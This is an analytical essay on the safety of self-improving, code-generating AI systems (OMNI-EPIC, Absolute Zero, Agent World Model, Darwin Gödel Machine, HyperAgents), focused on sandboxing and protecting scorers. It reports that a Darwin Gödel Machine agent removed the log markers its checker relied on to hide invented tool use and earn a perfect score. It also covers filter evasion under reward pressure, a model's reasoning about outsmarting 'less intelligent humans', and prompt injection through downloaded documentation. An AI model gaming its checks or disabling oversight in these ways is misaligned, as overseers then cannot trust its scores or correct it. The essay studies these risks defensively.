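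OMNI-EPIC is a first step towards what Faldor and colleagues call Darwin Completeness, the ability to create any possible learning environment. The term comes from earlier work by Jeff Clune, a senior member of the group. They would like the system to produce anything from logic problems to a quest to build a computer inside Minecraft. To get beyond PyBullet, they suggest that the system could "simply be allowed to generate any code", including code to download, install, modify or write simulators. They mention the safety risks of open-ended algorithms in their introduction, but not with this proposal.

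Each of these freedoms would expose something different.

Downloading a simulator requires outbound network access, which lets code inside a sandbox open connections to machines outside it. Code with this access can often also send files out or call a paid service. Downloads also bring in text written by strangers, which creates a risk of prompt injection. If the model had to read a simulator's documentation, anyone who could edit that documentation could plant instructions for the model there.

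Installing software means running code that neither the model nor the operator wrote. Some Python packages run their own code during installation. Language models sometimes invent package names, and an attacker who has registered one of those names can run code on the machine when the package is installed. Legitimate packages can also cause problems. If a new simulator needs a newer version of NumPy, existing environments may stop working or produce slightly different results.

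Modifying a simulator affects every task that uses the same copy. If the model halved gravity to make one jumping task learnable, every other jumping task in the archive would become easier too, and the list of what the robot has learned would no longer be accurate. Changing how the simulator detects contact would be worse, since the success checks in Tasks 25 and 76 both depend on it.

A model can write a new simulator without network access, which makes this safer in one respect. But physics written in plain Python is slow, so the model would have good reason to use a compiled language such as C++. Compiled code can call the operating system directly, so a restricted Python interpreter would not constrain it. New physics code would also have new bugs, and a robot that trains for two million steps has many chances to exploit them, as the evolved creatures in Lehman and colleagues' anecdotes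 did.

Generated code may technically already have most of these abilities, because it is ordinary Python. As far as the paper shows, OMNI-EPIC stays within PyBullet because of its prompts and examples. Changing the prompt might therefore be enough to give the model more freedom, and an operator who had never set up a sandbox might not notice that the change required one.

### Control and creativity

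Restricting these freedoms might also limit what the system can invent. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) consider this kind of tension fundamental to open-ended search, and ask whether it is possible to constrain such a search so that its products are safe.

Ecoffet and colleagues start from the point that the designer of an open-ended search influences its result indirectly. In ordinary machine learning, a designer who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the designer sets up incentives for a whole process and hopes that something valuable will emerge. The paper distinguishes the designer's ideal objective, the explicit incentives that drive the search, and the incentives that the resulting agents acquire, any of which can diverge from the others. In OMNI-EPIC, the ideal objective might be a generally capable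 agent, while the explicit incentive is to produce tasks that are interesting and learnable. The robot's own incentives come from reward functions like the one in Task 25.

Such divergence can be good. Evolution rewarded survival and reproduction, yet humans use contraception and care about justice and art. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that nearly everything of moral worth came from humans going beyond what evolution rewarded, so a designer who permitted no divergence might prevent the best results along with the worst. They compare two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and publish everything, including discoveries that make weapons more effective. In the other, a central agency controls what scientists study and share, and progress suffers greatly.

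Ecoffet and colleagues cite mixed evidence on whether people can steer the products of an open-ended process. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, which suggests that they can. But the cane toads that people released in Australia badly damaged the ecosystem without solving the problem they were meant to solve. Ecoffet and colleagues say they have few confident recommendations.

Sheth and colleagues go further, arguing that an open-ended system must trade off safety, speed and novelty, and that improving any two necessarily makes the third worse. They add that rules that suit a system early on may stop working as the system and its environment change. This second point seems right. In OMNI-EPIC, for example, telling the model not to change the imports makes sense while PyBullet is the only simulator, but would be useless once the model could install others.

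The evidence for the three-way trade-off is weaker. Sheth and colleagues call it structural, but they don't derive it from their definitions of novelty and risk. Their example is ClawHub, the public collection of skills for the personal agent OpenClaw. It reportedly grew to more than 5,400 skills within 60 days of the agent's launch, and a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities. This shows that a collection can grow faster than people secure it, but not that the same skills would have been less novel or slower to appear if users had run them in a better sandbox.

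Sheth and colleagues also suggest that low-stakes fields such as art and games can tolerate freer exploration than medicine or robotics. That is sensible advice about what a system produces, but it leaves out the risk to the computer that runs the generated code. Wang and colleagues' description of Minecraft as harmless has the same omission.

### Where isolation leaves creativity alone

Distinguishing the code from the world it simulates removes much of this conflict. Restricting what the code can access need not restrict the worlds it can describe. Task 76 could have ten bulldozers, or take place on the Moon, without the code needing a network connection or anyone's files. The lava lake, the dominoes and the restaurant don't require these either.

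There is a theoretical reason to expect this to hold widely. An environment receives the robot's action and returns an observation and a reward, and a program can do this for any computable environment using only computation and memory. Faldor and colleagues base their hopes for Darwin Completeness on Python being Turing-complete. Turing-completeness concerns what a program can calculate, so removing access to the network and the file system doesn't affect it.

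Isolation also helps with what Ecoffet and colleagues call selective discovery, the problem of finding good solutions without ever trying a catastrophic one. As a simple benchmark, they propose finding as many new robot behaviours as possible without testing one that crashes the robot into a wall. This is hard because the search must predict which behaviours will cause a crash. With generated code, the operator can often make failures easy to undo instead. If a program deletes every file in a temporary copy of the system, the operator can discard the copy, start another, and let the search keep trying risky programs.

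Sandboxing also need not slow OMNI-EPIC much, because starting a container usually takes seconds and training on each task takes about an hour. A sandbox without network access would therefore make the host much safer with almost no loss of novelty or speed, which is evidence against treating the three-way trade-off as a general law. Sheth and colleagues themselves recommend sandboxing while better oversight methods mature, and say they don't want to limit creativity broadly.

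The distinction is less helpful for memory and processor time, because every world uses both. A two-gigabyte cap would stop the giant lava lake, but it would also stop a detailed city in which a robot might learn a lot. A tighter cap protects the machine better but excludes more worlds. This trade-off matters little at OMNI-EPIC's present scale, where Task 76 consists of 21 simple objects and the robot, but it would matter more for a system meant to create any possible environment.

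It also fails when the task includes part of the real world. An agent cannot learn to use a live website without connecting to it, and code that can download any simulator on the internet needs internet access. An operator can restore most of the isolation by providing a recorded copy of the website or a fixed collection of simulators that somebody has checked, but the model can then choose only from what people have provided. In principle, the model could write a missing simulator itself, but rebuilding a mature one would take a lot of time and money even with a very capable model.

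Some risks arise only after something leaves the sandbox. Ecoffet and colleagues expected many near-term risks to arise when people transfer agents from simulation to the real world. A robot that learned to ram walls in Task 25 does no damage in PyBullet, but the training sandbox would not prevent damage if someone put the same network into a physical robot. Hughes and colleagues add that open-ended systems may create knowledge with harmful uses, and such knowledge can do harm after leaving even a perfect sandbox. They hope to borrow methods from reinforcement learning, such as safe exploration and penalties for side effects. These methods address the agent's behaviour in its environment, so a penalty for knocking over simulated vases would not apply if the environment code wrote a file to the host.

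Isolation also cannot ensure that the environment reports success correctly. The code that defines the world also checks whether the robot has succeeded, and it has to pass that result out of the sandbox. A success check that consisted only of `return True` would open no files, use no network and need almost no memory, so the sandbox's restrictions would not stop it. Every robot would pass, and the archive would fill with tasks that no robot had learned. To catch the error, someone has to compare the check with the task description or watch what the robot does.

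## Absolute Zero: practice tasks written as programs

Voyager's programs control a game character, and OMNI-EPIC's describe a world for a robot. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the programs are the exercises. One language model invents small Python puzzles and is trained to solve them. The paper appeared at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference.

Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. People usually have to collect these problems, and Zhao and colleagues expect the supply to become a bottleneck. In their system, the model writes the problems and a Python interpreter computes the answers. "Zero data" refers only to this practice material, since the starting models had already been trained on large amounts of text and code.

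### One model in two roles

Each task consists of a program, an input and the output the program gives for that input. The solver receives part of this and has to work out the rest. Take this invented program:

```python
def f(numbers):
    odd = [n for n in numbers if n % 2 == 1]
    return sum(odd) * len(odd)
```

For the input `[3, 4, 5]`, it keeps 3 and 5, adds them to get 8, multiplies by 2 and returns 16. The system can turn this into three kinds of task:

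- Deduction: given the program and `[3, 4, 5]`, predict the output, 16.
- Abduction: given the program and 16, find an input that produces it. `[1, 7]` is also correct, because the system runs the program on the answer and compares outputs.
- Induction: given some inputs with their outputs and a short hint, write the program. The solver might see that `[3, 4, 5]` gives 16 and `[7]` gives 7. The system then tests its program on pairs it has not seen, such as `[1, 1, 1]`, which should give 9.

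As proposer, the model receives six earlier examples and writes a new program with one input. For induction tasks, it takes a program from the archive, which Zhao and colleagues call a buffer, and writes new inputs and the hint. They supplied only one example, a function that returns its input unchanged, which the untrained model used to generate the first 256 valid examples.

The proposer's reward depends on how hard the task is for the current solver. The solver attempts each task eight times, and *s* is the share of correct answers. The proposer's reward is 1 − *s*, or zero if the attempts all succeed or all fail. The maximum is therefore 0.875, for a task solved once in eight attempts. The solver gets 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one in the right format and −1 for a formatting error. Both rewards train the same model.

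Every valid task enters the archive, even if it received no reward because it was trivial or impossible. Archived tasks can serve as examples for later proposals.

### What a program must pass

Zhao and colleagues describe three checks on a proposed program, in this order:

1. The system runs the program on its input. It must finish without an error and return something.
2. The program must not use any module on a list of forbidden ones.
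3. The system runs the program twice and compares the outputs, which must be equal.

If the software follows this order, the second check, like OMNI-EPIC's check for interest, comes too late to prevent harm from the first run.

The printed list has fifteen entries. Three deal with dates and clocks (`time`, `datetime`, `calendar`), one with random numbers (`random`) and two with hashing data (`bcrypt`, `hashlib`). Four start or manage processes and threads (`subprocess`, `threading`, `multiprocessing`, `pebble`). The rest are `logging`, `sys.exit` and three parts of `os`: `os.environ`, `os.path` and `os.sys`. The main text also gives `sys` and `shutil`, a module for copying and deleting files, as examples of what the check restricts, but the list includes neither `shutil` nor the whole of `sys`.

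The third check runs each program twice to remove puzzles without a fixed answer. This is a rough test, and Zhao and colleagues say they chose two runs to save computation. A program that returns a different value 1% of the time would still pass about 98% of the time. The check also compares only returned values, so it misses side effects such as a growing log file, as Voyager's judge does.

The prompt includes instructions to avoid reading files, making network requests and printing, and to write code that finishes within ten seconds. The checks don't test all of these. The instructions probably prevent many accidents, but models sometimes ignore such instructions, as they did in OMNI-EPIC's robot tasks.

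Zhao and colleagues ran the code with parts of the QwQ project's Python executor. They recommend services such as E2B, which runs code in remote sandboxes, "for safer code execution", thereby acknowledging that their own executor was not the safest choice. They trained on clusters of A800 graphics processors and don't describe a container or virtual machine around the executor.

Absolute Zero generates far more programs than Voyager. With 64 proposals for each kind of task at each of 500 training steps, a full run can produce 64,000 new programs for deduction and abduction alone, few of which a person would ever read.

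### Code that runs after the checks

The system runs the solver's programs as well as the proposer's, because the solver answers induction tasks with programs that have to be executed to be tested. With eight trial answers to each task, a full run could execute another 256,000 programs. Zhao and colleagues describe the module check only for proposals. The solver's prompt includes an instruction to avoid file access and network requests, but not the module list.

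Programs from the archive also run again on untested inputs. Suppose a program builds a list of *n* numbers, adds them up and returns the remainder after division by 7. With *n* = 10, it passes all three checks instantly. In an abduction task, the solver might then answer with *n* = 10 billion. That answer could be correct, but to check it the system would have to run the same program with a list that needs at least 80 gigabytes of memory.

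Limiting the memory and running time of every execution would handle this case, whichever role wrote the code. Checking the proposal more carefully would help much less, because the program is harmless for small inputs.

### A filter rather than a boundary

Most entries on the list seem intended to keep the puzzles usable. Clocks and random numbers make outputs vary. `hashlib` and `bcrypt` scramble data so that no solver could predict the result by reasoning. Threads and extra processes can disrupt the software that runs the tests. Few entries matter mainly for security, though `subprocess` can start other programs and `os.environ` exposes settings where people often keep passwords. In one printed example, determinism appears in the model's reasoning as the reason to avoid random and date operations.

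The list works reasonably well for this purpose. Checking against it takes little compute, applies to every proposal, and catches routine imports of `subprocess`. It can also reject harmless programs. The prompt forbids the listed words "in any form, even in comments", so if the check is equally strict, a puzzle about train timetables could fail because a comment contains the word "time".

The list does not protect the host from several kinds of harm. A program can use up memory or processor time, or open a file, without importing a module. The printed list also has no entry for network access. A program could also interfere with the scorer, because the published templates put the model's code and the test of its answer in the same piece of Python.

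Adding entries would narrow some of these gaps, but the check would still only look at the program's text. The process that runs the program keeps all its permissions, so one overlooked route is enough to let the program do anything those permissions allow. An operating system boundary restricts the process itself, so if the process has no access to a file, the program can't open it, however it tries.

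Python's history suggests that it is hard to restrict untrusted code from inside the language. The *rexec* module ran such code with access only to modules and functions "deemed safe". Allowing only listed items is stricter than forbidding listed ones, because anything nobody has considered stays blocked. But the developers disabled *rexec* in version 2.3 and removed it from Python 3, and its documentation warns of known vulnerabilities. The later escape from smolagents' restricted interpreter is another failure of the same general approach.

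Training could also reward the model for evading the filter. A proposal that fails the filter counts as badly formatted and receives −1, so the model learns to write programs that pass. The easiest way to pass is to avoid the forbidden modules, and presumably the model usually does. But a program that did something forbidden that the check missed would receive the same reward. Zhao and colleagues report no such case.

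Absolute Zero does report a milder example of the model meeting a requirement without serving its purpose. In an experiment they later dropped, the researchers required some new programs to use functions from earlier ones, and discarded those that didn't, hoping that the puzzles would become steadily harder. The model often wrote a function that called an old one and returned its result, which satisfied the rule but added no difficulty. The researchers suggest penalising this shortcut by running the code to check whether the new function does anything different. That would probably work here, because they had noticed the shortcut and knew what to test for. A module list also requires the operator to know about the gap first.

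### How much the models improved

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on three coding benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks, none of which supplied practice tasks. The table gives average scores in per cent before and after training. The overall score is the mean of the coding and mathematics averages.

| Starting model | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 |
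| Qwen2.5 7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 | 39.8 → 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 3B | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 14B | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 |

Llama and Qwen are families of openly available models, and the number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters. Among the Coder models, which are specialised for programming, the larger ones gained more. The gains in mathematics are more surprising, since the model practised only on Python.

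Absolute Zero's 7B Coder model scored 1.8 points above the best earlier model of its size, Open-Reasoner-Zero, which learned from 57,000 collected problems. This comparison is somewhat unfair to Open-Reasoner-Zero, which started from the plain Qwen model rather than the Coder version. When Absolute Zero also started from the plain model and trained on puzzles it wrote itself, it scored 46.8, close to Open-Reasoner-Zero's 48.6.

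Training the proposer improved results only slightly. The plain 7B model scored 46.8 overall when Zhao and colleagues trained it both to propose and to solve tasks, and 45.4 when they trained it only to solve tasks and prompted it for new ones. If this single comparison holds for other models, an operator worried about rewarding programs for passing a filter could drop that reward with a fairly small loss in performance. The generated programs would still need a safe place to run.

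Zhao and colleagues released their code, so others can repeat the training. Wingard's *reproducing absolute zero* describes a separate reproduction by a team of three, also with public code. Each user's setup determines how safely the programs run.

### The "uh-oh moment"

During training, Zhao and colleagues found several passages in the Llama model's reasoning that worried them. In one, from step 132, the model plans an "absolutely ludicrous and convoluted" function to puzzle other machine-learning models, and says the aim is to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment".

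Absolute Zero calls the passage potentially concerning, says that such a system still needs human oversight, and asks for more research on the passage's implications. It lists the lack of a method for safely managing self-improving systems as a limitation of the work. It does not claim that the model had acquired a hostile goal or report that the resulting program did any damage. It also doesn't say how common such passages were, or whether the model produced similar ones before training.

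The passage is less alarming when read alongside the prompt. The proposer has to write a puzzle for a "test subject", as part of what the prompt calls an IQ test, with an answer that is difficult to predict. The reward is also higher for tasks that the solver usually fails. A plan to outsmart whoever attempts the puzzle is a fairly natural, if grandiose, reading of that assignment. The contempt for "less intelligent humans" goes beyond the assignment, and Zhao and colleagues were right to publish the passage.

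This small model's reasoning is also an unreliable guide to what it does. In another example from the paper, the Llama model has to predict whether a function finds the word "code" at the start of "cookie". It invents a string, "codecandide", concludes that the test succeeds, contradicts itself and finally gives the correct answer, `False`. The scorer checks only the answer, so the model is rewarded.

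The host machine's safety depends more on what the program does than on any boast in the model's reasoning beforehand. A program written from a sensible plan could still exhaust the machine's memory, and a convoluted puzzle may be safe to run. Monitoring the reasoning might reveal a harmful intention, but the code still needs limits.

### Environments by the thousand

Later work moved from short puzzles to tasks in which a model uses tools. *Agent0* (2025) also starts without external training data, but divides the roles between a curriculum agent, which sets tasks, and an executor agent, which can call tools to solve them. By 2026, many projects used models to write entire environments for such training. *EnvACE* (2026) cites five from that year that generate executable tools, databases, tasks and scorers.

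*Agent World Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the largest sets of environments written by a language model. It used GPT-5 to write 1,000 environments with 10,000 tasks in total. Each environment imitates an online service, such as a shop or a travel site. GPT-5 first invents the service and ten things a user might want to do there. It then writes a database with sample records, a Python program with about 35 tools for reading and changing the records, and code that compares the database before and after an attempt. The agent in training can only call the tools and writes no code of its own.

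The environments average nearly 2,000 lines of code each, and the whole collection cost roughly $570 to generate. Paying someone to read it all would cost far more, because a reviewer reading 400 lines an hour would need about 5,000 hours.

As in OMNI-EPIC, the automatic check runs the code and allows up to five rounds of repair. To save money, Wang, Xu and colleagues accepted errors in up to 10% of the items at each stage. They say this process mainly fixes code that crashes and doesn't examine its meaning in any depth. For example, a refund tool that credited the customer twice could pass the check.

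They then had two other models look for bugs in a sample of 100 environments. GPT-5.1 reported at least one bug in 74% of the environments, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 83%. Many of the bugs were minor, but the two models judged 14.0% and 11.5% of the tasks impossible to complete because of bugs. In a manual inspection, 44% of the bugs came from unusual inputs that the code didn't handle. An agent learning by trial and error is likely to supply such inputs. About 4% of training attempts ran into an environment error.

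These faults led Wang, Xu and colleagues to use GPT-5 as the final scorer, with the database comparison as evidence. GPT-5 can attribute a failure to the environment instead of the agent. An agent trained with this scoring, based on the 8B model from the newer Qwen3 family, scored 65.9 on BFCLv3, a benchmark of tool use. The agent scored 60.0 when trained with scoring by code alone, and 55.5 when trained with scoring by a model that lacked the database evidence. The untrained model scored 53.8. Better scoring therefore made imperfect environments much more useful for training, but it did not limit what their code could access.

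Wang, Xu and colleagues say that they test components "in an isolated environment" and start 1,024 isolated copies at each training step, using 526 of the environments. Their account of the pipeline doesn't say how the isolation works. The copies may be isolated only in that each has its own database, which would keep one agent's purchases from changing another's shop but would not protect the host machine.

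The answer also matters to other people because the environments are public. Hugging Face's *Environments*, a catalogue for a project called OpenEnv, lists the whole collection as ready to run. Anyone who downloads it runs programs written by someone else's model, as with a shared Voyager library.

Other systems produce fewer environments. *EnvScaler* (2026) also generates tool environments as code. Wang, Xu and colleagues count 191 of them, and in their comparison, bugs blocked about half of its tasks. *EnvFactory* (2026) uses only 85 environments in seven fields, which it builds from real resources and verifies automatically. It reports better results than earlier methods that often used five times as many. If that result holds up, operators might not need thousands of environments, and people could realistically review 85.

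A language model can instead invent each tool's response, so that no generated environment code runs. This avoids the risk such code poses to the host, but the responses can contradict one another, and every step needs another call to the model. Wang, Xu and colleagues tried this with GPT-5 as the simulator. The 8B agent scored 52.5 on BFCLv3, slightly worse than without training, while the 14B agent scored 67.7, not far below the 70.2 it reached with code. For larger agents, the safer method may therefore reduce performance only slightly, though it is still slower.

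In Agent World Model, GPT-5 writes the environments in advance and does not learn from the results, so the system is not an open-ended learning agent. The operator therefore has time to inspect the environments before training, and GPT-5 is not rewarded for writing ones with exploitable faults. Wang, Xu and colleagues suggest that a future version could have the trained agent help write new environments. The operator would then have much less time to inspect them, and the agent might learn to write environments in which it scores well.

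## The Darwin Gödel Machine and HyperAgents: agents that edit their own code

A faulty Voyager skill mostly causes trouble when later programs call or copy it. If the stored program is the agent itself, a fault can affect everything the agent writes afterwards, including its successors. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) contrasts Voyager and OMNI-EPIC with later systems, pointing out that these two never rewrite the mechanism that improves them. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, rewrites part of its own.

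The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Zhang and colleagues consider such proofs impossible in practice, so their system tests each change on a benchmark instead, which means running the new code before it has been shown to help.

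### One generation, step by step

The archive starts with a single coding agent, a Python program that sends prompts to a language model and gives the model two tools, a command shell and a file editor. The agent improves by editing the prompts, tools and workflow around the language model, which never changes.

The system first samples a parent from the archive. Each agent has a weight *w* = *s* × *h*, where

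*s* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) and *h* = 1 / (1 + *n*).

Here α is the share of benchmark tasks the agent solves, and *n* is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5. A childless agent that solves a fifth of them has a weight of 0.047. Once the better agent has nine such children, its weight falls to 0.05, and the two are about equally likely to become parents. Weak agents therefore keep some chance of producing a useful descendant.

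A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then reads the parent's source code and the log of a task the parent failed. o1 proposes one general improvement, worded like a feature request to a programmer. The parent edits its own code to implement the request, which produces a child.

The child attempts ten benchmark tasks, and fifty more if it does well enough on those. On SWE-bench, the larger benchmark, the strongest agents get another 140. A child enters the archive if its program runs and it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. On SWE-bench, the self-edits left only 51.3% of the children still able to edit code.

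### What 80 iterations achieved

SWE-bench consists of real problems from open-source Python projects, and Zhang and colleagues used a subset that people had checked for solvability. Over 80 iterations on each benchmark, the share of tasks the best agent solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on the SWE-bench subset and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages. The agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, models from 2024 and early 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

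The SWE-bench result comes from a single run, which cost about $22,000. Three runs on a smaller set of Polyglot tasks gave fairly similar results, with a mean of 40.7% and a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The table compares the full system with versions that each lack one part. Its Polyglot column also uses the smaller set.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
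| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

In the version shown in the third row, a program written by people makes all the edits, and the agents it produces only solve benchmark tasks. This version still achieved nearly two thirds of the full system's gain on SWE-bench. If further runs confirm this result, an operator could avoid the safety risk of having altered agents write their successors and keep much of the benefit.

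### What each safeguard can stop

Zhang and colleagues run the agents and their self-edits in isolated sandboxes, which are Docker containers in their published code. If an agent deletes the wrong directory, the container should protect the host's files, but it doesn't stop the agent from ruining its own code or misusing a connection the operator has left open. Some connection is necessary because the agent's program calls the language model. Zhang and colleagues describe the agents' network access as limited. The model reads in the shell tool's description that it has no internet access apart from a mirror of common software packages, but only the network settings can enforce this.

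Each execution has a strict time limit, which stops endless loops. The limit is less useful against quick damage or an agent that makes thousands of paid model calls before the deadline. Testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, and the better agents tended to cost more to run. A separate spending limit would cap these costs directly. Zhang and colleagues also mention resource limits but don't give amounts.

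The agents may edit only their own Python code. They cannot change the archive or the rule for choosing parents, so an agent can't rewrite that rule to make itself the parent of every later agent. This restricts which files an agent edits, but not what the edited program does when it runs. In their ethics statement, Zhang and colleagues also say that agents may edit their own code "and evaluation harnesses", the programs that run and score the tests. Their account of the method describes no such edits, so this may be loose wording. Anyone repeating the experiment should make sure the agents cannot edit those programs.

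The archive also records which earlier code, prompts and model produced each agent. People can use this record to trace a fault and return to an earlier version, but it doesn't prevent the faulty version from running.

Zhang and colleagues monitored performance and code changes during the runs. They don't describe requiring a person to approve a child before it ran. This would have been feasible, since 80 changes in two weeks is about six a day. Following everything the agents then did would have been much harder, because 80 agents attempt at least 800 benchmark tasks in total and can run many shell commands for each.

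### How unlikely is malicious code?

Zhang and colleagues warn in their repository's README that the software executes "untrusted, model-generated code". They consider it "highly unlikely" that this code will do anything overtly malicious under the settings and with the models they use, but say it may still behave destructively because the models are limited in capability or alignment.

This is a fair assessment of their own experiments, in which they found no malicious behaviour. But it addresses only open malice, and half the child agents lost the ability to edit code, which suggests that incompetence is the more pressing problem.

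The reassurance also applies only to particular models and settings. Users can substitute other models and choose other benchmarks, which may contain hostile material. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) found that faults self-editing agents learn from a tampered benchmark can persist in later generations. However, Roesner and Kohno could produce such faults in the Darwin Gödel Machine only after changing one of its prompts.

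### A perfect score without a solution

Zhang and colleagues also used the system to address a problem with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its prompt had become very long, the model sometimes wrote out a command and its result as ordinary text without running the command. In one example, the made-up result showed that six tests had passed. SWE-bench runs its own tests, so this wouldn't count as a pass, but it could lead the agent to stop before it had fixed the bug.

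For this experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the usual benchmark score with a score from 0 to 2, averaged over three SWE-bench tasks. An agent could earn up to one point for not inventing tool use and, once it had managed that, up to one more for actually using tools in every call to the model. To detect invented tool use, they had the agent's program add special markers to its log whenever a tool actually ran. The model copied these markers when it imitated the log records, so a marker in the model's own text showed that it had invented the tool use.

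One agent achieved the perfect score of 2.0 after only two changes in its lineage. It had stopped logging the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The model could still invent tool use, but the check could no longer detect it without the markers. Another agent scored 1.67 without cheating, so selecting by score alone would have favored the wrong agent. Its ancestors had improved the detection of invented tool use and tried measures such as removing invented results from the text.

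The archive contained the change behind each agent, so Zhang and colleagues could trace the perfect score to the edit that removed the markers. The edit looks harmless out of context because it replaces the markers with a more structured record of each tool call, and its comments describe it that way. A reviewer would have to know that the scorer depended on the old format to recognise the problem.

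It's also unclear whether the model meant to cheat, since Zhang and colleagues hid the checking functions from the agent while it edited itself. They report that the agent cheated more often when they didn't hide the functions, but they give no counts.

### Keeping the scorer out of reach

Generated code must not be able to edit the scorer. Otherwise the system may select agents that change how they are scored rather than agents that improve at the task.

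Hiding the checking functions wasn't enough in this case, because the agent's own program produced the log they examined. An operator therefore has to protect the data the scorer checks as well as the scorer's code. Here, a separate program could have executed the tool calls and kept its own record of them. Any tool result in the model's text without a matching entry in that record would then be made up, whatever format the agent used for its log.

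Voyager has the same weakness, since its judge relies on an inventory that a skill can fill with a chat command.

Even with a protected scorer, an agent might raise its score by learning a benchmark's answers instead of becoming a better programmer. This could have happened in the Darwin Gödel Machine, because the prompt for the diagnosing model included SWE-bench's private tests, and the answers could have reached the agent through that model's proposals. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and edits by hand and found no memorised solutions. The best agent from the SWE-bench run also solved 28.9% of Polyglot tasks, twice as many as the original agent. Memorised SWE-bench answers could not explain that improvement. Still, leaving the private tests out of the prompt would have been safer.

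Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring a component that agents cannot modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest of the system. This seems a sensible extension of the same rule, since an agent that can edit its own stop mechanism may disable it by accident.

### HyperAgents and the editable meta agent

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the instructions for diagnosing an agent's failures, and the agents cannot change them. This arrangement suits programming because an agent that gets better at programming should also get better at editing itself, whereas getting better at judging research papers doesn't help an agent edit itself.

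*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by making the improvement procedure editable too. The system, developed at Meta and released as HyperAgents, is a single program containing a task agent, which solves the problems, and a meta agent, which can change any part of the program, including itself. The meta agent's first instruction is simply to modify any part of the code base. It also receives the location of earlier results and the number of iterations left.

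The meta agent can change prompts, tools, memory, logging, error handling and the way the program calls the language model. It cannot change the evaluator, the task data, the underlying model or the number of iterations. In the main experiments, it also cannot change how the system chooses parents. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say they fixed these parts partly to prevent agents from gaming the evaluation.

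This follows the rule about scorers fairly closely. The agent can still edit its logging, as could the agent that removed the markers, but that does no harm if the scorer ignores the agent's logs. In one set of tasks, the agent predicts whether a conference accepted a paper, and the scorer compares the prediction with the real decision, so changing the log cannot improve the score. The system also withholds the final test tasks from both agents. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this prevents answers from leaking but doesn't rule out gaming the training tasks.

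On the full Polyglot benchmark, HyperAgents improved from 8.4% to 26.7% in 80 iterations, roughly the same gain as the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its accuracy in predicting paper acceptance rose from 0% to 71.0%, compared with 63.0% for a human-designed reviewer program. The first agent scored 0% because it answered in the wrong format, so some of the improvement came from learning to give a valid answer.

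Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also tested whether an evolved improvement procedure works in a new field. They used agents from the paper-review and robotics tasks to develop graders for olympiad mathematics. In 50 iterations, transferring only the meta agent produced a median gain of 62 percentage points, and transferring only the task agent a gain of 10. Because this makes the meta agent more useful to share and reuse, a fault in it could spread to fields where nobody had tested the agent.

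Some meta agents created a memory file to keep conclusions for later generations. In one note, they recorded that generation 66 accepted 94% of papers after an over-correction, and in another they proposed stricter criteria. These notes helped the agents correct mistakes, but they can also influence later edits as much as code does, so a person who reads only the Python changes could miss the reason for a harmful edit.

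### Opening up the fixed parts

In a further experiment, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues let the agents rewrite the rule for choosing parents, starting from random choice. The best agents averaged 49.1% across paper review and robotics, compared with 42.8% under random choice and 53.2% under the human-written rule. None of the differences was statistically significant, so the experiment found no evidence that keeping the rule out of the agents' reach lowers performance.

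It also prevents one faulty agent from neglecting the most promising branches of the archive or favouring its own. This could happen in the editable version, where the newest agent's code chooses the parents.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues nevertheless see promise in letting future agents change the evaluation process, and eventually the environment they run in. Letting agents change the evaluation would remove the protection against gaming that the researchers give as a reason for the present design, and letting them change the environment could remove the sandbox. A more cautious version might let agents propose new tests while people decide which ones count towards the score.

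### How HyperAgents applies and runs a change

According to the HyperAgents documentation hosted on Mintlify, the meta agent writes a diff, a list of lines to add and remove. The system applies the diff to the repository without waiting for a person to approve it, then runs the resulting program in a Docker container. After each generation, a script removes the container and restores the original files so that leftovers from a failed agent don't affect the next one.

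The documentation repeats the README's judgement that overtly malicious code is highly unlikely, but lists more ordinary risks. An agent may misunderstand its task and delete files or use too much memory. It may write valid code that breaks the evaluation or produces misleading scores. Small misalignments may also add up over many generations, which is a good reason not to rely on the README's judgement in a long run. The documentation notes that the system is designed to push the model's behaviour in new directions, where there is least assurance that it will stay aligned.

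According to the same documentation, the Docker sandbox is "not a complete security boundary", since code inside it might still make network requests or fill the available disk space. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues describe stricter conditions for their experiments, with enforced limits on memory and computation and no general access to outside networks. The documentation says users set the memory and processor limits themselves, so people who download the code may not have the same protection.

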